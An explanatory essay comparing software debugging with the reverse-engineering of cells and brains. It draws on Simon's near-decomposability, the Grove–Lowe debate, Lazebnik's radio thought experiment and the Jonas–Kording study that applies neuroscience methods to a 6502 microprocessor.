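# Why biological systems are hard to reverse-engineer: the comparison with software

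## What debugging requires, and why cells are said to resist it

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished system functions by examining and perturbing it, without its plans. Engineers do it to competitors' machines and to old software whose programmers have left. Biologists do something similar when they take living cells apart, disable one piece and watch what changes. Debugging is the narrower job of finding and repairing the cause of a fault, and much of medicine is loosely a form of debugging. Programmers often trace a fault in a very large program to a single line within days, while the causes of many common diseases remain unclear after decades of research. The usual explanation is that cells evolved instead of being designed, so their parts overlap, do several jobs at once and depend on one another in ways that nobody specified.

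### How a programmer finds a fault

Andreas Zeller's textbook *Why Programs Fail* (2009) begins with a chain of causes. A programmer writes a defect into the code. When the code runs, the defect corrupts the program's internal state, which later causes a failure that a user can see. The person debugging starts from the failure and has to reason backward. In *Scientific Debugging*, Zeller gives the example of a small program that should sort the numbers typed after its name but, given 11 and 14, prints 0 and 11.

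The programmer first runs the program again on the same input to check that the same wrong answer comes back. The next step is to simplify the problem, which the course notes at Saarland University describe as finding out which circumstances are irrelevant and leaving them out. The programmer then narrows the fault to a component. The University of Illinois' *Debugging Code* recommends a binary search, in which the programmer checks the values halfway through. If they are already wrong, the bug lies earlier; otherwise it lies later. Each check halves the steps left to search, so in the ideal case twenty checks are enough for a million steps.

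In the sorting program, the search ends at the sorting routine, where the programmer pauses the program and reads its memory. The user supplied two numbers, but the routine is sorting three, because the count it received includes the program's own name. It has therefore read one slot past the end of the list and sorted the zero stored there to the front. The programmer subtracts one from the count, changes nothing else, and reruns the program, which now prints 11 and 14.

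That last run tests the programmer's explanation of the failure. Zeller calls a theory a "diagnosis" only if it explains the earlier observations and also predicts new ones, such as the failure's disappearance after the fix. According to course slides from the University of Washington (2014), a programmer who skips this check may have understood only a symptom.

Each step depends on something programmers seldom have to think about. Rerunning is informative because a computer will normally do the same thing again given the same program, input and starting state. The binary search works because values pass between routines at known points, their defined interfaces, so checking the values at one point tests all the steps before it. Inspection requires readable source code and the ability to freeze the system and look at it without disturbing it. The zero counts as an error only because somebody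 specified that the program should sort its input.

### The same requirements in a cell

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into a related molecule, RNA, which usually serves as the template for a protein. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes and do most of the cell's chemical and mechanical work. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has a gene for an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) that splits lactose, the sugar in milk. When lactose is absent, another protein binds to the DNA next to the gene and blocks the copying. When lactose arrives, a product of it causes the blocking protein to detach, and the cell starts making the enzyme. This control over when a cell makes a gene's product, and how much it makes, is called gene regulation.

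A mutation is a change in the DNA sequence. If a mutation disables the blocking protein, the bacterium produces the enzyme all the time. A knockout is an experiment that removes or disables one gene or part. A bacterium whose enzyme gene has been knocked out cannot live on lactose alone. Growth on lactose is a phenotype, an observable trait. Fitness is the number of surviving offspring an organism leaves compared with its competitors, and it depends on the environment. The knockout severely reduces fitness where lactose is the only food, but has little or no effect where glucose is plentiful.

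This resembles debugging in that somebody changed one thing, reran the system and located a function. Biologists can even read the bacterium's whole DNA sequence, but it has no comments, and there is no specification to check it against. The nearest thing to a specification is fitness, which ranks whole organisms without assigning a purpose to any single protein. The philosophers Boudry and Pigliucci (2013), in *The mismeasure of machine*, treat this gap as the main problem with reverse engineering in biology. Someone who finds an unfamiliar tool can consider what its maker wanted, and can usually assume that most features are there for a reason. An organism had no maker, and some of its features are leftovers or by-products, for which it is also easy to invent a purpose. As a result, several accounts of what a part is for fit the same observations, a problem known as underdetermination.

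### Four things that "understanding" can mean

Disputes about whether anyone can understand a cell often conflate separate abilities, such as repairing a system, replacing its parts and predicting its behaviour. The drug L-dopa is an example of repair. It relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease because the brain turns it into dopamine, a signalling chemical that the disease depletes, but it does not stop the loss of the cells that make dopamine. Replacing a part instead requires knowing what the part receives and what it must deliver, so a surgeon can transplant a kidney without an account of every gene at work in it. Prediction may require no knowledge of the parts. An operator who has watched a server for a year may be able to predict quite precisely when it will slow down without having seen any of its code.

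The most demanding sense is the ability to state the algorithm, the procedure by which the system gets from input to output. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels of explanation for an information-processing system and illustrated them with a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. It adds, because addition is the right way to combine prices. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and the steps it uses to add them, for example digit by digit from the right with a carry. The implementation level covers the parts that carry out those steps, such as gears or transistors. A complete list of the gears would not explain why the machine adds, and knowing that it adds would not help much with fixing a jammed gear.

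### Near-decomposability

Narrowing a fault to a component requires a system with parts whose internal behavior depends little on the other parts. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon made this condition precise in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), where he imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between its rooms, and only thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach the same temperature after some hours, though the rooms still differ. After some days, the whole building is at one temperature.

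The table gives Simon's numbers for two of the rooms, A with three cubicles and B with two. Each entry is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A2** | 100 | – | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| **A3** | 0 | 100 | – | 0 | 2 |
| **B1** | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | 100 |
| **B2** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 | – |

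The large numbers sit in two blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is small or zero. A matrix with this shape is nearly decomposable. If the cubicles are of equal size, the temperature T of cubicle *i* changes at the rate

dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ),

where rᵢⱼ is the entry in the table. Now add up the equations for the three cubicles of room A. The flows inside the room cancel, since whatever A1 loses to A2, A2 gains. Once each room is even inside, the heat entering A is (2 + 1 + 1 + 2)(T_B − T_A), or 6 times the difference between the rooms. A single number has replaced all the detail of which cubicle touches which. The speeds separate as well: temperature differences inside a room die away at a rate of about 100 or more, and the difference between the rooms at a rate of 6/3 + 6/2 = 5, some twenty times slower.

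Simon's general result is that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Analysis by parts needs both properties. Because of the short-run independence, an investigator can study room A alone and trust the result, and a sudden oddity in A probably began there. Because of the aggregation, the investigator can then combine the results for each room without tracking every pair of cubicles. If the entries between the rooms were as large as those within them, and uneven, both properties would be lost. Warming one cubicle would quickly warm cubicles in both rooms, the heat passing from A to B would depend on which cubicles in A were warm, and the division into rooms would be arbitrary. Simon thought that complex systems without such a hierarchy of parts might "to a considerable extent escape our observation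 and our understanding."

Simon calculated that a burglar blindly trying combinations on a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever one dial reaches its correct setting, the average falls to five hundred. A programmer who inspects values between routines gets similar feedback, but only if each routine can be right or wrong on its own.

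Simon argued that evolved systems do have this property, using a parable about two watchmakers whose telephones keep interrupting them. Each watch has about 1,000 parts. Tempus builds his in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so an interruption loses him only the current one. If the chance of interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes roughly 4,000 times as long per watch. On this view, the complex forms that have had time to evolve are those built from stable intermediate forms. Simon warned against taking the number seriously, and he left it partly open whether nature is hierarchic or whether people fail to notice the parts of it that are not.

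The history of molecular biology fits both possibilities. Molecular biologists have worked by decomposing cells into parts and assigning each operation to a part, and this approach was extremely successful, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Systems and Synthetic Biology* (2017) recounts. The same detailed work then revealed crosslinks between processes that they had assigned to separate mechanisms. Cells clearly contain some modules, but how strongly those modules affect one another has to be measured.

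### Grove, Lowe and Pande

The comparison between cells and engineered products became a public quarrel in November 2007, when Andrew Grove, the former chief executive of the chip maker Intel, attacked the drug industry and academic medicine in a speech to the Society for Neuroscience. Grove had been treated for prostate cancer and now had Parkinson's disease. Begley (2007) described the contrast behind the speech in *A Research Revolution*, an interview for *Newsweek*. Over Grove's career at Intel, the number of transistors on a chip grew from roughly a thousand to nearly ten billion, while the standard treatment for Parkinson's remained L-dopa.

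Grove complained much more about how researchers behave than about what cells are like. He thought that research lacked the urgency of the chip business and that peer review rewarded conformity. Above all, he objected to how the field handled failure. In its early days, Intel could not make a device the same way twice in a row, and Grove made his name on a team that found out why. According to Begley's report on the speech, *Andy Grove Where Are the Cures*, Grove said that drug companies tend to abandon a compound that fails in trials, and so lose any evidence that it worked in a minority of patients with particular genes.

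Derek Lowe, a drug-industry chemist, replied on the blog *In the Pipeline* in a post titled "Andy Grove: Rich, Famous, Smart and Wrong" (title recorded in Star Chamber's *Grove*, 2007). Lowe wrote that medical research is harder than semiconductor research, and "that's partly because we didn't build" living things. He argued that people who make a device from the ground up have a head start in understanding it, whereas biologists arrived after billions of years of evolutionary tinkering. Star Chamber, also a blog, sided mostly with Lowe but pointed out that he did not address peer review. That seems a fair objection, since Grove could be right about grant committees even if Lowe is entirely right about cells.

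The supposed mistake became known as the "Grove fallacy", and in 2018 Vijay Pande challenged the label in Scientific American's *How to Engineer Biology*. Pande, a former Stanford chemistry professor, is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and invests in companies that apply computing to biology, so he has a stake in the answer. He conceded that evolution has left much "technical debt" (a programmers' term for shortcuts that make later work harder), but argued that people can design with materials they are still discovering and that biology has a hierarchy of reusable parts. His best example is CAR-T therapy, in which researchers join protein modules to make a patient's own immune cells attack a cancer. He argued that with automated experiments, measured targets and steady improvement, people could eventually design drugs the way engineers design bridges, with few failures.

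Some of this is weaker than it looks. Pande attributes thousandfold falls in the cost of computing and genomics over a decade to improvements of 30 per cent a year, but that rate compounds to only about fourteenfold in ten years. A thousandfold improvement requires doubling every year. *Real-World Synthetic Biology* (Davies, 2019) surveyed projects that had reached the market or were close to it, and found a lot of trial and error but few of the features people associate with engineering, such as predictive models and standard parts. CAR-T does show that people can usefully recombine some biological parts, which is understanding in the sense of replacement, but it doesn't show that anyone could find the cause when the result malfunctions.

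A biologist with long experience in drug companies pressed that point in the Omics! Omics! post *No, the Groves Fallacy Can't be Retired Yet* (2018). Pande had invoked the Apollo programme, but Apollo's engineers knew nearly all the steps before they started, whereas almost every new drug reveals unsuspected biology once people take it. The post then compares drug discovery to repairing a corroded railway bridge. An engineer would normally find the worst steel and replace it. Under the conditions of drug discovery, nobody could look at the steel, and the engineer would have only reports of an odd shimmy. The repair crew would have to spray rust treatment on the bonnets of passing cars and hope that enough dripped off in the right place.

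A week later, Omics! Omics!'s *Failure* (2018) compared post-mortems in engineering and drug development. When the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River collapsed, investigators went through the wreckage and found one defective eyebar. The blog's author had also worked at Infinity Pharmaceuticals on IPI-926, a cancer drug that the company hoped would weaken the tissue that shields pancreatic tumours from chemotherapy. The drug had done well in genetically engineered mice, but Infinity stopped the trial early because patients on it were dying faster than those in the control group. The drug may have been toxic to these particular patients, the idea about the shielding tissue may have been wrong, or the drug may have set off some other mechanism in the tumours. The author could see no good way to find out which. In debugging terms, the trial was a single failed run that left no record of the internal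 state and could not be repeated.

These replies are persuasive about drugs, but they make a different point from Lowe's. Most of the obstacles they describe are problems of access. Investigators cannot see inside, cannot deliver a change where they want it, and cannot run the same patient twice. A cell designed by an engineer would pose most of the same problems if it were as small and as hard to reach. Some of the difficulty may also come from how biologists work. In a comment under *Failure*, someone who had worked in both fields complained that biologists blame a "bad batch of reagents" for a failed experiment without asking what was bad about it. One anonymous comment proves little, but it repeats Grove's original charge, and Intel's early devices were not repeatable either until people worked at it.

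### The argument in premises

The following case against debugging a cell draws on Lowe's reply and on Boudry and Pigliucci, who describe the products of evolution as a "patched-up network of interlocking and partly redundant components".

1. Debugging works well only where investigators have a specification, can repeat a failure exactly, and can study parts separately because the system is nearly decomposable.
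2. Designed systems, software among them, mostly meet these conditions, because people had to build, test and repair them.
3. Natural selection works without a plan and preserves whatever reproduces well, however hard the result is to analyse.
4. Cells therefore contain parts that can cover for one another, so that removing a part may show nothing.
5. Cells also contain parts with several functions, so that changing one part has many effects.
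6. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in a cell, and the measurements that biologists can make often fail to single out the real one.
7. Conclusion: the methods of debugging fail on cells, or work only slowly, and they do so because cells evolved.

Experiments can check premises 4 to 6, which are about cells. If they are true, they strongly support the claim that cells are hard to debug. The "because" in the conclusion also depends on premise 2 being true of the large, old programs that people actually maintain, and on evolution, rather than size or poor access, being what makes the parts overlap. Defending it also requires an answer to Simon's watchmaker parable, which gives a reason to expect selection to favour separable parts even without a plan.

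## Testing biologists' methods on a radio and a microprocessor

According to the case against debugging a cell, evolution makes cells hard to reverse-engineer. One way to test this is to apply the methods biologists use on cells and brains to a machine that people designed and already understand. If the methods explain the machine, evolution is more likely to be the cause, but if they fail there too, some of the difficulty must come from the methods.

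### Lazebnik's radio

*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) is a thought experiment in which biologists apply their methods to a broken transistor radio. Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which a cell kills itself. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, but models that had seemed complete were failing, and new facts seemed to add to the confusion. Lazebnik suspected a general flaw in how biologists approach problems, so he tried their approach on a problem with a known solution. The radio has about a hundred components, comparable to the number of molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway, the chain of reactions by which a cell converts one kind of signal into another.

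The imaginary biologists know only that the box should play music. They get funding to buy many identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts into families by shape, size and colour. Some repaint the parts to see whether the sound changes, and publish many papers on it. Removing parts one at a time works better, as does shooting the radios with metal particles and collecting the ones that malfunction. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose loss stops the music and names it the Serendipitously Recovered Component, or Src (also the name of a real gene). Because the wire connects a long extendable object to the rest of the radio, that object is named the Most Important Component, or Mic. Then a student elsewhere discovers a graphite object, the Really Important Component, or Ric, and shows that radios can play without Mic. Supporters of Mic and Ric argue until somebody finds a switch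 that determines which of the two a radio needs, and the switch is named the Undoubtedly Most Important Component.

These parts are presumably a telescopic aerial, a second aerial inside the case for other wavebands, and the switch between bands. Each laboratory in the story reports a correct result, but none realizes that the radio receives on more than one band, and removing more parts would not reveal this.

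Once the biologists have a file on every part, connection and removal, Lazebnik asks whether they can repair the radio. They sometimes can, for example when a part that is red in working radios is black in the broken one and smells of burnt paint. A new red part will then probably fix the radio. He thought the drug industry's demand for a "target" assumes that every disease is like this. But the old radio also has tunable components, and it may be silent because several of them are slightly off. All the parts are then present, undamaged and correctly connected, so comparing it with working radios shows nothing wrong. As with Simon's safe without the clicks, correcting only one component might not bring back any music, so the biologists would have to find the right settings by luck.

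An engineer or a trained repairman could fix the radio, and Lazebnik attributed the difference to language. Biologists draw a favourite protein in the middle of a diagram with two-way arrows to everything else, and write that a balance between two groups of proteins "appears to control" whether the cell survives. Neither the diagram nor the sentence predicts anything definite. Engineers use standard symbols with fixed meanings and record the quantities that matter, such as the capacity of each capacitor. Other engineers can therefore recognise an amplifier in a device they have never seen and calculate what it should do. They can then check whether measurements disagree with the calculated values, and Lazebnik pointed out that biochemists used to discover missing enzymes through such discrepancies.

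Lazebnik also answered common objections to using engineering methods in biology. To the claim that cells are too complex for these methods, he replied that an approach that is inefficient on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one. He added that "complex" partly means "not yet understood", since the inside of his radio would overwhelm most biologists but an engineer would understand it easily. He called the belief that cells are fundamentally different from engineered objects the "urea syndrome", after the scientists who two centuries ago thought that only a vital force in living things could produce organic chemicals, and were shocked when a chemist made urea from inorganic ones. Some colleagues said that biologists knew too little for formal descriptions, but Lazebnik thought that without such descriptions they would not find out what they needed to measure.

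Formal language does not seem enough to explain the whole difference. The engineer also knows what a radio is for, what a capacitor does and how people usually build receivers, because people designed radios and wrote down how. This is the head start Derek Lowe described. Lazebnik partly concedes the point in a caption, where he mentions that the circuit diagram of his own radio was lost, "which, in part, explains why the radio remains broken." A formal notation for cells would also be of limited use until someone had measured the values to put in it. But his observation about tuning does not depend on his argument about language. A system can fail even when no part is faulty, and a search for faulty parts will miss this in a designed machine as well as in a cell.

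### Kamoun's smartphone

In *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?* (2017), Sophien Kamoun objected that Lazebnik had left out history. In his version, well-funded aliens study smartphones until they perfectly understand every component, signal and response to the user. They still cannot explain why the letters are arranged as QWERTY, because the layout comes from an early commercial typewriter. An alien named Karla Darwin makes progress by collecting many phones instead of dissecting one. She notices that some keyboards begin with AZERTY, discovers that the layout goes with the user's language, swaps keyboards to see how people's typing changes, and finally finds old typewriters in an antique shop.

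Kamoun's phone example adds a method that Lazebnik's radio story lacks, since Lazebnik's radios are all identical. Biologists can compare related organisms that differ slightly, and ask which differences affect function and which are accidents of descent. The example is weaker as an argument that history makes organisms hard to reverse-engineer. Kamoun's aliens already know how the phone works. They can't explain why it has this layout and not another, but nobody needs to know that to repair a keyboard. History does, however, mislead an investigator who looks for the present purpose of QWERTY.

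Kamoun also argued that biologists can often change an organism without fully understanding how it works. He compared the genome to software and the organism to hardware, and people who write apps do not need to understand the phone's electronics. He is right about many edits, and the ability to make them belongs with repair and replacement among the senses of "understanding". But an app developer can look up how the phone's existing software will respond to each command, and biologists have no such manual for the genome. Kamoun relied on evolutionary comparison to make "educated guesses" instead, and he expected the real power of editing to appear only once biologists understood the trade-offs that constrain evolution. His approach therefore still requires some understanding, though not the kind Lazebnik wanted.

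### A chip as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied biologists' methods to a real machine, which Lazebnik had only imagined doing with a radio. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game console. A group called Visual6502 had already removed the packaging from several of these chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed them through microscopes, and traced the wiring using software and human labour. This produced a complete list of the chip's 3,510 transistors and their connections. A transistor is a switch with three terminals. The voltage on one, the gate, controls whether current flows between the other two.

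A simulation built from this list runs the original games. Jonas and Kording used three, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the animal's "behaviours", and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulation was too slow to play and had no working joystick, so the chip only started the games up.

Most of the usual excuses for failing to understand a brain do not apply to the 6502 microprocessor. It has one kind of transistor, whereas a human brain has hundreds of kinds of neurons. It does the same thing every time, and an experimenter can record or change anything in it. There is also an agreed explanation of how it works, which computer science students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into control signals. Those signals switch on the registers (small stores that each hold one byte) and the arithmetic logic unit, which adds and subtracts. That unit contains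 an adder for whole bytes, built from one-bit adders. Each one-bit adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead anyone toward this description.

Jonas and Kording had already tried one of the methods. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2015) described an algorithm that groups the cells in a wiring diagram into types according to which other cells they connect to and over what distance. On the mouse retina, its groups largely matched those of anatomists. On the part of the 6502 that contains the X, Y and S registers, it separated transistors that store a bit, two groups that mostly invert a signal, and a group that controls when the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. In 2015, Jonas and Kording presented these groups as types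 that a computer architect would recognise, but two years later they called the same result "superficially impressive" and nowhere near an explanation of how the processor works. Both descriptions seem right, because the groups are real but they needed the original schematics to say what each group does.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

In a lesion study, researchers destroy part of a brain and observe which abilities disappear. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the chip by disabling every transistor, one at a time, and checking whether each game could still draw its first frame.

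| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the chip.) The 186 transistors in the second row could mislead a neuroscientist. If losing one stops Donkey Kong but doesn't affect the other two games, the neuroscientist might conclude that it is a Donkey Kong transistor, just as researchers have assigned functions to patches of brain.

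No transistor on the chip is specific to one game. A game is a list of instructions on a cartridge, and all games draw on the same set of instructions that the processor can carry out. A broken transistor might spoil the carry from one particular digit of the adder to the next. A game whose opening instructions never produce that carry will start normally, while a game that needs it may crash. If only Donkey Kong needs it, researchers will label the transistor as specific to Donkey Kong, although its job is to carry a digit. Testing a fourth game might change the label. The measured effect is real, but it depends on the program and the test as well as the transistor. Lazebnik's biologists made the same mistake when they called the aerial the most important component after testing radios on one band.

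Jonas and Kording thought that lesions would have told them far more if they had been able to make the chip repeat a single operation. They didn't do this, partly because nobody can make an animal's brain do it either. This makes the comparison fairer to neuroscience as people practise it, but it also limits the result to lesions studied during complicated behaviour, rather than lesions in general.

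The "lesion" forced a transistor permanently on instead of removing it, so it is only loosely comparable to a gene knockout. The test was also easy to pass, because a game only had to draw its first frame. Nearly 45 per cent of the transistors had no visible effect when lesioned, but some of them may be essential for the second frame or for a different program. A lesion can have no effect even if no other part takes over, because the game may not use the affected circuit before drawing a frame. Biologists also find that many gene deletions change nothing they can see, and often suspect that another gene has taken over. The chip results are a reason to check first whether the test required the deleted gene at all.

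### Recording the chip at work

The other methods that Jonas and Kording tried only record activity. For several, they counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike", the brief electrical pulse that neurons use to signal.

A tuning curve plots how often a neuron spikes against some property of the outside world. If a neuron fires most for vertical lines, researchers may infer that it helps to detect them. Jonas and Kording plotted the activity of transistors against the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors were much more active at some brightness levels than at others, and some of their curves had a single neat peak. Jonas and Kording knew what the five transistors they displayed did, and none was directly connected with brightness. The transistors' activity and the picture probably both changed as the game moved through its stages.

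They then examined which of 64 transistors switched on together. Almost every pair was only weakly correlated, but the transistors did not act independently. Assuming independence gave badly wrong predictions of how many would switch at the same moment. Real neurons also combine weak pairwise correlation with strong collective correlation, and neuroscientists often hope that this pattern reveals how neurons interact. A collection of simple switches produced it too, so the pattern alone is weak evidence about the mechanism.

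Averaging the activity over a region of the chip, much as an electrode does in the brain, gave signals that looked like brain recordings. Different regions had different rhythms, and the power at each frequency roughly followed the kind of curve that some researchers take as evidence that the brain operates near a critical state. On the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation and carry little information about how the computation works.

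With these regional signals, the authors could also ask which region influences which. The usual tool is Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. It compares two predictions of a signal Y, one from Y's own past and one that also uses the past of another signal X:

Yₜ = Σₖ aₖYₜ₋ₖ + eₜ

Yₜ = Σₖ aₖ′Yₜ₋ₖ + Σₖ bₖXₜ₋ₖ + eₜ′

X is said to "Granger-cause" Y if Y can be predicted with clearly less error from the past of both X and Y than from Y's past alone. Jonas and Kording used a version that also takes the other regions into account. It correctly showed that the decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds arithmetic results. But it also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder during Donkey Kong, though these work independently, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall.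 A neuroscientist who got the same results from a brain would have no way to tell which were correct.

Finally, the researchers tried to reduce the recording of all 3,510 transistors to a few underlying signals. Their method approximates the table of activity X as a product WH of two much smaller tables with no negative entries. One table gives how strongly each transistor takes part in each signal, and the other gives how each signal changes over time. They used six signals, because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose meaning they knew. Some of the six tracked the clock that keeps the chip in step, and one tracked the line that indicates whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it. In one sense this is the best result of the set, because the method found quantities that the designers had deliberately put there, though knowing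 that a processor has a clock and reads memory does not explain how it adds.

### How much the failure proves

According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), when Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some people told him they had had the same idea ten years earlier, and others told him he was attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought the paper made explicit what most thoughtful people in the field already believed. Terrence Sejnowski, of the Salk Institute, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have circuits that can take over from damaged ones, their responses vary, and they rewire themselves as they learn, so in his view the brain's software is its hardware. A small team built the 6502 to a specification, whereas evolution shaped the brain over millions of years, and he saw no reason to expect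 the same methods to work on both.

Jonas and Kording listed many of these differences themselves and warned against generalising from processors to brains. But most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is smaller, has no random variation, and does not reorganise itself after damage. If a method fails on the chip, its users need a specific reason to expect it to do better on a brain.

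Tyler Benster gave one such reason in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*. Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues had used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in zebrafish larvae. The fish's behaviour changed in graded and sometimes surprising ways, and they even swam more often after losing an area thought to be important for swimming. A damaged processor usually either crashes or runs, so a lesion in a brain might be more informative than one in a chip. But a graded change in behaviour still doesn't show by itself what the destroyed neurons do, so the problem of the Donkey Kong transistor remains.

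The objection that the study attacks a straw man has more merit. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" presents its work as a test of the "naïve use" of these methods, on three programs that did little more than start up. A good laboratory would combine methods and design tasks that distinguish between hypotheses. The study does show that complete data and standard analysis are not enough to explain how the processor works, even though it has no evolutionary history.

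Biologists' methods also fall short on a chip that a team of engineers kept orderly, so the overlapping parts, multiple functions and hidden backups produced by evolution cannot be the whole reason for the difficulty. But the study had no evolved chip of the same size for comparison, so it cannot show how much evolution adds, which could still be a large amount.

The simulated 6502 meets almost every requirement for debugging, since its runs repeat exactly, its modules are separate and anyone can inspect its state. The missing requirement is the specification, which Jonas and Kording withheld from their analysis. Without it, a neuroscientist looking at a transistor's activity does not know that the transistor belongs to an adder, or that adders exist.

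### Doing better on the same chip

Jonas and Kording thought that people could do better with experiments that isolate one computation, analyses that look for a hierarchy, and above all better theories. Someone who knew that processors contain adders, for example, could search for them. Kording considered each method in the slides of a talk, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?* Lesions might work if they were tested on targeted instructions instead of whole games. Tuning curves might work if one ran many programs and related the activity to the instructions. Dimension reduction would need far more data and many more states of the chip. For regional rhythms and Granger causality, he wrote that he had no idea.

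Benster proposed working from the bottom up. An experimenter would set the voltages on a single transistor and learn that it is a switch, then control a handful and recognise logic gates, then move on to an adder, and finally use the wiring diagram to put the pieces together. This would work on a 6502, but only because its pieces have identifiable boundaries. A one-bit adder has three inputs, two digits and a carry, so eight tests describe it completely. An adder for whole bytes has seventeen inputs and 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possible input combinations. Someone who sees that it consists of eight one-bit adders in a row needs only the eight tests and knowledge of how the adders are connected. Near-decomposability keeps the number of tests small. Benster accepted that nobody knows what the corresponding modules of the brain are, or whether the brain has a comparable hierarchy.

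Engineers who examine unfamiliar chips already work with this kind of knowledge. The survey *SoK* (2026) covers two decades of research on reverse-engineering hardware, which people do, for example, to check that a chip from an outside supplier contains no backdoor. Engineers start with what they call a "sea of gates", much like the Visual6502 wiring list, divide it into groups, and compare the groups with known structures such as registers and arithmetic circuits. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) describes a tool that searches for carry chains, the wiring that passes a carried digit along an adder. It found the arithmetic logic unit of a simple 8-bit microprocessor, the kind of structure the neuroscience methods missed. Across the test circuits, though, an average of 54.19 per cent of the elements belonged to a module built around a carry chain,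 and the tool could match only 29.08 per cent of those modules to a known operation.

So analysts can at least partly reverse-engineer chips of this kind without plans if they know what to look for. That knowledge carries over from one chip to the next because designers build adders in similar ways. This advantage of designed systems is separate from their modularity, since the same approach might fail on even a perfectly modular cell if biologists had no catalogue of modules to search for.

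In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) used training data instead of human theory to find causal links in the 6502. At 320 moments, they forced each distinct transistor into a different state and recorded which others changed within half a clock tick. They then trained a neural network to identify these effects from recordings of the undisturbed chip, using half of the transistors, and tested it on pairs from the other half. They scored each method by its average precision, which is 1 if it ranks every real pair above every false one. Guessing would score around 0.01, because real pairs were rare, about 300 out of 36,000 in one stretch. On Donkey Kong, Granger causality and ordinary correlation each scored 0.13, and the trained network scored 0.48. Without further training, the network scored 0.44 on Pitfall and 0.49 on Space Invaders.

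That is a large improvement, and it also shows that the older methods had detected something, though not reliably enough to trust any single answer. It required an answer key made by disturbing thousands of parts, which would be very hard to get for a brain. The result is a list of which transistor affects which, still a long way from an explanation of addition. The list also depends on when the effects are measured. Forcing transistor 452 changed many others at one point in the game and very few at two earlier points, although the wiring was the same throughout. Wang and Kording attribute this partly to signals from the graphics chip to the processor, which they had not included in the analysis. A wiring diagram shows the routes an influence can take, but which routes are open changes from moment to moment.

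### Known answers as a test of methods

On a project page titled *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas explained that the study arose because neuroscientists need the right data to test their algorithms, but need working algorithms to tell whether the data are useful. They can avoid this problem by testing the algorithms on a system with ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of how it functions. The 6502 has since become a standard example of such a system. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024), a survey of data for testing methods that infer causes, includes it alongside the Causal Chambers, which supply measurements from real physical experiments whose causal links researchers already know.

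Such a test also needs a rule for what counts as passing. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) addressed this in response to the microprocessor study, treating reverse engineering as faithful summary. Under this definition, a good account must be much shorter than the system while preserving what matters about it, so storing a simulation of the entire system does not count. The Visual6502 simulation, which reproduces the chip's behaviour transistor by transistor, would therefore fail as an explanation, although it is useful for experiments.

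Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, extended the idea to newer methods. Many of these explain an output by its gradient, the rate at which it changes when an input changes very slightly. The original simulation did not provide gradients, so they rebuilt the whole Atari console in software that does, and confirmed that memory and screen matched an established emulator exactly on 64 games. They then tested how the joystick affects the picture in Space Invaders. The joystick moves the player's cannon, but the simplest gradient was zero everywhere, which would mean that the joystick does nothing. This happened because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, so a very slight change of input never shifts it. There was no sign of error, and they could recognise the result as wrong because they already knew what a joystick does. When they replaced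 the whole number with a smooth approximation, all of the gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. They have not yet used the console to rank explanation methods.

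## How evolution builds without a plan

Analysts can partly work out an unfamiliar chip because its designers arranged parts with known jobs according to a plan. Cells evolved without one. Mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs, and those that help it leave more offspring tend to spread. *Evolution and Tinkering* (Jacob, 1977) compares this process to tinkering. An engineer foresees the product and has materials and tools made for the job, while a tinkerer uses whatever is lying around, such as string, scraps of wood or old cardboard, and turns a broken chair into a radio cabinet. The tinkerer's materials have no fixed function, and each might be used in several ways.

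Selection acts only on results, so a mutation that helps an animal breathe can spread even if the arrangement it produces is clumsy. Evolution also cannot shut an organism down to rebuild it. Every ancestor had to survive long enough to reproduce, so every change had to leave a working organism.

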